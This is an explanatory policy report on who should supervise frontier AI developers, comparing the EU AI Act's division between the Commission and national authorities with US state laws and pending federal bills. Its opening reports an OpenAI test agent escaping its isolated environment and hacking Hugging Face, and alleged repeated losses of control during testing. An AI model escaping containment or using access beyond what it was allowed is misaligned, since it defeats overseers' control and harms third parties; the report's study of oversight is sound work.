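# Central or national supervision of frontier AI developers

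## What supervision is and at which level it can sit

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in almost any field. Supervision is continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand information, inspect, and require changes. Governments in the United States and Europe are now building such oversight for AI and have to decide who will do it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, are based in San Francisco but have users all over the world. Their supervisor could be California, the US federal government, the European Union, or any state or country whose people would be harmed if a model went wrong.

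In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had already sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described that inquiry as the first real test of the EU's AI rules. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. Both authorities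 stepped in only after the incident and had to ask the companies what had happened.

### Rules, supervision and enforcement

"Regulating AI" can refer to three different powers. Legislatures and agencies make rules that apply to every firm of a certain kind. Supervisors watch particular firms over time. Attorneys general, agencies and courts punish breaches. An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), asked for something close to all three: standards for developers, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to secure compliance. Bank regulators routinely separate rule-making from supervision. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as monitoring banks for unsafe practices and making sure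 they correct them, which is closely tied to writing rules but distinct from it.

Each power can sit at a different level of government, as a dispute over American banks showed. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for confidential lending records to check whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. A federal statute of 1864 leaves the inspection of national banks to a federal office, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Both the office and a banking trade group sued to stop him. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association, L.L.C.* (2009), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that supervising a firm and enforcing the law against it are "two different things", and that the statute reserves only supervision to the federal government. So the state writes the fair-lending law, a federal office inspects the banks, and the state's attorney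 general may sue them under that law.

The majority compared what each official can do. A supervisor may inspect a bank's books at any time without giving a reason. An attorney general who sues must file a complaint, survive a motion to dismiss and follow the rules on what evidence one side can demand of the other, and a judge can stop a speculative search for evidence. The Court therefore let New York sue, but barred its attorney general from issuing subpoenas to national banks on his own authority. Four justices disagreed about the lawsuits because they found the statute's old term for supervision, "visitorial powers", ambiguous enough that the federal office could reasonably claim enforcement too. The boundary between supervision and enforcement is real, but lawmakers have some freedom in where they put it.

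The 1864 statute protects only banks, and Bonta did subpoena OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew of. OpenAI told Boone that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. The dispute shows the difference between an enforcer, who asks for records after something has gone wrong, and a supervisor, who has the right to read them beforehand.

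### The case for supervising developers

Peter Wills makes the most developed argument for government supervision of AI companies in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI. Supervision, as he describes it, combines access to information with discretion. Supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at every level and examine new products before release. Depending on what they learn, they may offer informal guidance, ask for a change of practice, delay a launch or begin formal proceedings. They can therefore act on a concern before anyone has written a rule to cover it or brought a case to court.

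*Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the research by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how American bank examiners escalate. They can begin with a confidential notice that lists what the bank must fix, and if the bank does not fix it they can move to a public order, a fine or a limit on the bank's growth. The review also explains why economists think rules alone fall short. Anyone can verify "hard" information, such as whether a bank's capital exceeds the legal minimum, so a rule can rest on it. "Soft" information, such as how well a firm manages its risks, takes effort to gather and judgement to assess. However, a government that commits itself in advance to a fixed response may restrain a firm better than one that uses discretion, even if the response later turns out harsher than the facts required. Which approach is better depends on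 how uncertain the firm's condition is and how much it costs to find out. Frontier AI is plainly uncertain, which favours discretion, but it is probably also expensive to inspect, which counts against it.

In Wills's version for AI, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more. At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also learn about models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a rule that applied only when a model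 goes on sale would not have covered it.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a similar target for different reasons. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should apply to the company rather than to any one model, because some of the danger comes from poorly guarded algorithms, employees bent on sabotage, or several weak models working together. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. Wills thinks computing power is a natural starting point for identifying them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in a California bill of the same year. They suggest a spending threshold instead, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They leave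 open how deep the oversight should go, and their scheme could accommodate either a duty to disclose or constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

Wills concedes that officials with wide discretion can act arbitrarily, that firms may not know how to comply, that the supervisor's files become a target for hackers, and that its remit tends to grow. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he also grants that supervisors hold real power, at times with limited accountability. He therefore argues that governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. His case depends mostly on the claim that nothing else will work, which is also the easiest part to dispute. A reader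 who expects disclosure and lawsuits to be enough has no reason to accept the rest of his argument. The conditions also provide no recourse for a company or citizen when a supervisor gets it wrong.

Another risk is capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the firms it supervises. AI companies pay far better than governments and know far more about their own systems. Wills replies that an agency can offer talented people public service and real decisions to make, and that the rest depends on careful design, but he does not show that this would be enough. Research on bank supervision gives him some support. Hirtle and Kovner call the evidence mixed but note that recent work suggests capture may not play a large role in the United States and Europe. They also cite a study by Nicolò Fraccaroli that found fewer bad loans in countries where the central bank shares supervision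 with a separate agency, perhaps because two bodies are harder to capture than one. The study did not compare levels of government, but the same reasoning would give some support to having more than one supervisor.

### Four arrangements

The word "national" refers to different levels of government in the EU and the United States. In the EU, a national authority belongs to a member state, such as France or Ireland, which is the lower level. In the United States, "national" usually means federal, the upper level, as in "national bank". The terms "central" and "local" avoid this ambiguity. A central supervisor, such as an EU body or a US federal agency, acts for a whole union or federation. A local supervisor acts for a single EU member state or US state. The home supervisor is the local supervisor of the place where a firm has its headquarters or legal seat.

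Under central supervision alone, one body inspects developers and local authorities do not. The EU's AI Act comes close to this by putting general-purpose models under the Commission. The usual argument for central supervision is that "multiple audits and surveillance under rival oversight regimes" would leave firms uncertain, as the Supreme Court said in an earlier banking case that *Cuomo* quotes.

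If supervision is only local, each state or country can inspect the firms that do business there, or all can rely on the supervisor in a firm's home state or country. Relying on the home supervisor is cheaper, but its decisions have spillovers, meaning harms and benefits outside its territory. If California made a lenient decision about a San Francisco company, it would collect much of the resulting tax revenue, while people elsewhere would bear much of the risk. The United States has so far legislated locally. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), though these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports rather than inspections.

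*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2020) defines hub-and-spoke supervision as a system in which a central agency has authority over the banks but relies on local supervisors to collect the information it acts on. The European Central Bank has supervised the euro area's largest banks in roughly this way since 2014. This arrangement makes decisions uniform and keeps inspectors close to the firm, but it depends on inspectors investigating thoroughly even though someone else decides what to do with their findings.

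Finally, both levels may supervise the same firm, in parallel or by taking turns, as state and federal examiners do with many American banks. Three bills before Congress could lead to parallel supervision. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, one would place government evaluators inside the companies, and none would preempt (displace) stronger state laws. Two supervisors cost more than one and may each leave the hard work to the other, but they may also catch each other's mistakes.

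Assigning supervision to one level of government does not determine which level holds the other two powers, writing laws and suing under them. Someone can consistently want a single federal inspector for AI developers and also want states to keep using both of those powers, as New York may do with national banks.

### Five tests

Expertise is the ability of a supervisor's staff to judge for themselves what a developer shows them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments are short of it, and with so few firms to supervise, spreading the specialists across fifty states or twenty-seven countries looks wasteful. If a central team found faults in a company that local examiners had passed, that would be good evidence for central supervision. Local supervision would have the stronger case if the best specialists would not leave the cities where the developers are, and a local office there hired them.

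Consistency means treating similar conduct in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how it could fail if two states adopted similar laws but counted computing power differently, so that the same model was covered in one and exempt in the other. The case for central supervision is stronger if local supervisors reach different verdicts on the same facts, especially if the lenient ones are where the firm employs the most people, but weaker if the central body's own teams differ just as much. The value of consistency also depends on the quality of the supervisor's judgement, because a danger that a sole supervisor misses will be missed everywhere.

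Local knowledge is information about a firm or place that people gain by being close to it and can hardly put in a report. The banking literature calls it soft information, and it is the main thing a distant supervisor stands to lose. If firms take more risks after their supervisor moves further away, that counts against centralising. If examiners who work from documents and system logs in another city find as much as those on site, the objection is weaker. Closeness also has a drawback. Hirtle and Kovner describe the basic trade-off in the theory as one between local supervisors' better information and their reasons for sparing a troubled bank, such as worry about the local economy.

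A supervisor is legitimate to the extent that those subject to it accept its authority as rightful and it answers to them. OpenAI's spokesman complained to Boone that California's suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. A supervisor of the whole industry would be less open to that charge. But Californians elect their attorney general and can vote him out, while people in Texas or Portugal cannot, and nobody can vote out a Commission official. Surveys of whom people trust help assess a supervisor's legitimacy, as does the record of whether legislatures and courts can question it and overturn its decisions.

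Capacity covers the staff, money, technical access and legal powers that a supervisor can use. It differs from expertise, because an expert office may still lack the right to see a developer's records. For comparison with bank supervision, Hirtle and Kovner put the US Federal Reserve's professional supervisory staff at about 3,700. Legal powers alone are weak evidence of capacity. Better measures are the inspections a supervisor carries out, the documents it obtains and the changes firms make as a result. A central agency with broad authority but too few staff would do badly on all three. A state can also do badly, as California did if Bonta's account of what OpenAI sent him is right.

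## Who supervises frontier AI developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides supervision according to what a company makes. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". Frontier developers usually make both models and systems, so which authority supervises a given product depends on where the law draws the line between the two.

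### The Commission's power over models

*Article 88*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust the work to its AI Office, one of its own departments and not an independent agency. Because the power is exclusive, France cannot open its own case over the models of Mistral, a developer based in Paris. Marcelin contrasts this with EU data protection law, which national authorities enforce. In cross-border cases, they cooperate through a "one-stop shop" led by the authority where the firm has its main base.

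Most developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

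The Commission can also put a smaller model in this class. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expect developers to contest such decisions, perhaps as far as the EU's Court of Justice. They consider the right to contest a necessary check on the Commission, but warn that rich companies could use it to delay the stricter rules.

To check compliance, the Commission can demand documents and other information it needs. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Commission can then require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

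Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's guide, artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists refusing access and supplying deficient information as separate grounds for a fine. The Commission could therefore fine a developer solely for answering it the way OpenAI allegedly answered California's attorney general.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission plays down the change in August 2026. Its AI Office was already holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still prefers to try these before using formal powers. Outsiders will therefore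 see little of the supervision unless the dialogues fail, much as American bank examiners take their first steps in private.

The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market. The Commission's authority is therefore less certain over a model that a company is still testing, as in the Hugging Face case.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

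Under the original Act, the AI Office also supervised any system developed by the same company as its underlying model. Without that rule, ChatGPT could have had one supervisor for the model and up to 27 for the chatbot. In *Recital 161* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), one of the numbered explanations that open the Act, the legislators said the rule was meant to avoid overlapping powers. They left all other systems to national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states had to designate these authorities by August 2025. Marcelin found in March 2026 that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states.

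The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, expanded the Commission's supervisory role. The original *Article 75* gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" AI systems whose makers had also developed the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead makes the office "exclusively competent" to supervise these systems and enforce the rules on them. It also extends the office's remit to systems made by other companies in the model developer's corporate group, and to systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. The division is now as follows.

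| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| A system from the model's developer or a company in the same group | The AI Office, with exceptions for some sectors |
| A system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| Any other system that an outside firm builds on the model | National authorities |
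| An outside firm's use of any of these systems | National authorities |
| Systems that EU institutions supply or use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

The exceptions leave certain systems under national authorities even when the same company makes both the model and the system. They cover AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also cover certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The legislators explained that some of these fields already have specialised supervisors. This argument relies more on supervisors' knowledge of a sector than on their knowledge of a country, since a French medical-device inspector may have more in common with a German one than with a French bank examiner.

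The exceptions do not apply to systems within the largest platforms. The AI Office supervises those systems whatever their purpose. The exception for finance depends on who provides the system. If a bank buys a chatbot from a frontier developer, the AI Office still supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises how the bank uses the chatbot.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, than it has over the models that run them. For systems, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection, and they can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. Its powers over models under the Act are limited to requests for information, evaluations, corrective measures and fines, and do not include a right to enter premises. The right of entry for systems covers only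 premises in the EU, which limits its use against companies with headquarters in San Francisco.

Many of the duties that national authorities are supposed to supervise do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring or education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

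### The reasons for centralising

The Act gives only a brief reason for putting models under the Commission. *Recital 162*, in the European Commission's version, gives the aim as making the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". The legislators offered no evidence for this argument. The Commission had set up the AI Office only in January 2024, so a lot of the expertise they had in mind did not exist yet. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent technical staff, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

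The argument is still plausible for models, because specialists are scarce and the technical questions are the same in every member state. It is weaker for systems, because judging a hiring tool, for example, may require knowledge of local employers and labour law. For systems, the legislators relied more on consistency. They wanted to avoid overlapping authorities, and in the Omnibus they cited "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and the reach of systems linked to general-purpose models.

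A central supervisor could take several forms, and Novelli and colleagues compare three. A Commission department would give the Commission the most control, while a separate EU agency would be more independent of it. They prefer a combination, with a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies, because they think it would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. They argue this only briefly and do not test it against the record of existing agencies. The EU chose something closer to the first design, placing the AI Office under the Commission's political leadership.

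They also set out three options for member states. A new AI agency could recruit specialists but would take time to create and might know little about particular industries. An existing regulator would know its industry but might neglect the rest of the Act. The third option is a "competence center" inside an existing regulator, where lawyers and computer scientists would work together on specific cases. They suggest that Germany house it in the financial regulator, BaFin, which has experience with machine learning in banks, or in the network regulator, which already oversees online platforms. A member state that follows this advice will have AI supervisors who know at least some of the industries they inspect, but companies may face a bank specialist in one country and a telecoms specialist in another. This could lead to the uneven enforcement that, Marcelin reports, worries researchers.

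### How the levels work together

Member states contribute to central supervision through the European AI Board, which has one representative from each state. The Board advises and coordinates. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model but does not need its agreement.

The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if a majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The guide says outside warnings could be important because the Commission has said that, for developers who follow an approved code of practice, it will focus on checking that they keep to it. National authorities can also ask the panel for advice, though they may have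 to pay for it.

The AI Office in turn depends on national authorities when it investigates systems. It can carry out an inspection itself or ask a national authority to do so on its behalf, which would be a form of hub-and-spoke supervision. If a company obstructs the office's inspectors, the national authority must help and may call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter a building, the judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary. The office must also warn a national authority before restricting a system in that authority's market, but does not need its consent.

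The law is less clear about how AI supervisors and bank supervisors should share information. In an opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) noted that it supervises the soundness of banks but does not enforce the AI Act, which is the job of national market surveillance authorities. Authorities that also supervise banks under the ECB's system must report to it any findings that may matter for its work. The ECB asked for an explicit legal basis to share information with market surveillance authorities in return, for example on how a bank manages the risks of its AI systems.

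In credit scoring, for example, a bank may use closely linked models to calculate how much capital it needs and to decide who gets a loan. The ECB or a national bank supervisor assesses the first use, and a market surveillance authority assesses the second. They probably do so at different times and could give the bank conflicting instructions. The ECB conceded that better information-sharing would not completely solve this problem. The legislators cited the ECB's opinion in the Omnibus but did not add the legal basis it had asked for.

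### One model, two products

If a developer in San Francisco sells a large model in the EU and also runs a chatbot on it, the AI Office supervises both. If a software firm in Lisbon then uses the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to Portuguese employers, a Portuguese authority supervises that tool.

If the Portuguese authority suspects that the chatbot breaks the law, it cannot fine the developer. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request that sets out the facts and the rules at issue. The office must take "utmost account" of the request but has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time for a product that the developer may update several times in that period.

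If a Portuguese employer uses the chatbot instead of the hiring tool to rank applicants, the Portuguese authority supervises the employer's conduct and the AI Office supervises the developer's. If the authority thinks the chatbot itself fails to meet the Act's requirements, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate the chatbot.

National authorities supervise the hiring tool at first. Employment is a high-risk use, so the main duties for the tool will begin in December 2027, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports. If the Portuguese authority then finds that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, it can examine the Lisbon firm's documents and test the tool, but the cause may lie in the model, which the firm knows little about. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information and failed, it can ask the AI Office, which decides what information is relevant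 and must provide it within 30 days.

The Portuguese authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers against the developer, though Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply. The Lisbon firm can complain too, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Only the Commission can order the developer to fix the model. The Portuguese authority can act against the tool, but other products with the same fault may stay on sale.

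If the developer bought the Lisbon firm, the tool and the model would belong to the same corporate group. The AI Office would then take over supervision of the tool, even if the same Portuguese employers were still using it to rank the same applicants.

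## Who supervises frontier AI developers in the United States

No American statute gives any authority the power to demand access to a frontier model and test it, as the AI Office can in the EU. Three states require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Federal officials have intervened in the release of particular models, but under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Since 2025 the political debate has mostly been about whether Congress should override the state laws. It has only recently turned to what kind of federal supervision would replace them.

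### What the states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The three laws impose nearly identical main duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares them with a federal proposal. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and decide when to use a model internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone.

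The state laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines, penalties and additional requirements. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations there can carry penalties of up to $3 million. Both states also require large developers to keep ownership filings with state agencies up to date, and only Illinois requires independent audits.

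New York put a new office for the RAISE Act inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office receives developers' reports, and the attorney general brings any lawsuit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that the department can also write some rules, which could make the disclosure duties stricter. However, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he doubts that a state financial regulator could police Californian software companies as rigorously as the US Department of Commerce could, for practical and constitutional reasons.

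Bullock finds similar weaknesses in the other two laws. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to make it write a better one. In Illinois, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the law doesn't explicitly authorize any state agency to define that term. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by causing them the least trouble.

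None of the three laws places an official inside a company or lets an official request whatever documents seem relevant, so the states have rules and enforcement but very little supervision.

### Floors and ceilings

Valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law. Preemption is express if Congress writes a clause specifying which state laws it displaces. It is implied if a court infers it, for example because a firm cannot obey both laws, the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law from which a court could infer much preemption, so the dispute is about express clauses.

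A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If the requirement were a ceiling, it would override New York's deadline, and developers could take the full 15 days in every state.

Congress can also preempt state rules without creating a federal supervisor. It can cancel a state's reporting duty in one sentence, but setting up a federal supervisor with officials, money and a legal right to information takes much longer legislation and several years. If Congress only cancels the state duty, California's oversight through these reports ends and no federal agency takes it over.

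### The attempts to displace state law

The first big attempt to block state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of a budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that some feared the proposal broke the Senate's limits on what a budget bill may contain, so a committee rewrote it to make compliance a condition of certain broadband funding. A later compromise cut the moratorium to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Bullock says it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

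President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. It also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so this proposal too would limit the states without creating a new supervisor.

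The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, was a more serious offer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted preemption, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had wanted more oversight. The draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and made it a regulator. Every six months, large developers would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", a private auditor with access to unredacted documents. Federal and state attorneys general could have gone to court over violations.

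In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought this could displace all three frontier laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum and Bullock agree. It is less clear which other laws would have been affected, because the draft spared laws on what happens after a model's release and, as the Forum points out, many state laws do not separate the two stages. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have remained enforceable, but a law that companies could meet only by training the chatbot differently might not have.

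Bullock thinks a court would read the clause broadly. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had instead banned the sale of certain pork, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouse operations. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by calling a rule about AI training a rule about AI products. Bullock expects that the draft would have displaced parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws and perhaps some child-safety laws. He would have accepted the federal scheme if it replaced only the three frontier laws. Because the clause reached further, he judged the draft harmful on balance, though he called its federal framework the best yet proposed.

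Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July, when they introduced the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, still objected to the preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

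In September, preemption was still a condition of passing a federal law, and Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, the main bills had dropped preemption.

### Federal oversight without a statute

While Congress debated, the executive branch began deciding which models could go on sale. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on powers of doubtful legality, and gave Anthropic no due process.

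The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 less strictly. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners, and in July the administration gave it a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. In August, a group of senators wrote to the administration to ask which agencies and officials make such decisions and under what law. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, lists the Commerce Department, CAISI, the National Security Agency and others as candidates. A developer would find it hard to appeal a decision without knowing which agency made it.

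The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with companies on 29 September 2026, is the administration's attempt at more regular supervision. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could miss the deadline without breaking the law. The audits could also have the problem that Bullock sees in Illinois, since the companies hire the auditors. State laws remain in force alongside the accord.

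### The bills pending in December 2026

The three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department differ over who would examine the companies. The table compares them with the July version of FRONTIER and a draft that Anthropic has been showing to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Who would examine developers | Strongest federal power | State frontier laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private auditors with a federal licence | Suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time | Displaced | In committee since 23 July |
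| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verification organisations | Block a dangerous model | Stronger laws survive | Trahan's bill; Obernolte is not a formal sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Refuse approval before release | Stronger laws survive | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block release; limit the growth of capabilities | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |
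| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Some displaced | Unpublished until a leak in October; Anthropic is revising it |

Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. Every frontier developer would have to publish reports on its models. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A private verifier would continuously assess companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and could see their unredacted records at any time.

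A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend development, release or internal use of the model for 45 days. Each renewal would last 90 days and require a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the bill would have ended improvised decisions like the one on Fable 5, at least where officials gave catastrophic risk as the reason.

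This version would also have let state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports and let them sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. Unlike New York in its dealings with national banks, the states would have had the unusual role of enforcing federal rules while losing the power to write their own on the same subjects.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three December bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create a licensing system, making the administration's current practice of approving releases a legal requirement. Only SAFE AI would have federal staff test models, including those a company uses only internally. It would also make companies liable for unintended harm their models do to others and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months,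 but the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

SAFE AI's sponsors say states could go beyond its requirements. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy of Utah, its only Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards.

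Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher threshold for federal action. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the draft, which Politico obtained. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic later conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after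 a safety backlash*, The Next Web, 2026).

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses after that, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Do the state laws conflict?

Supporters of a ceiling usually start by claiming that developers face a patchwork of state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the lawmakers cited avoiding such a patchwork as a reason for uniform standards in their summary of the July FRONTIER Act.

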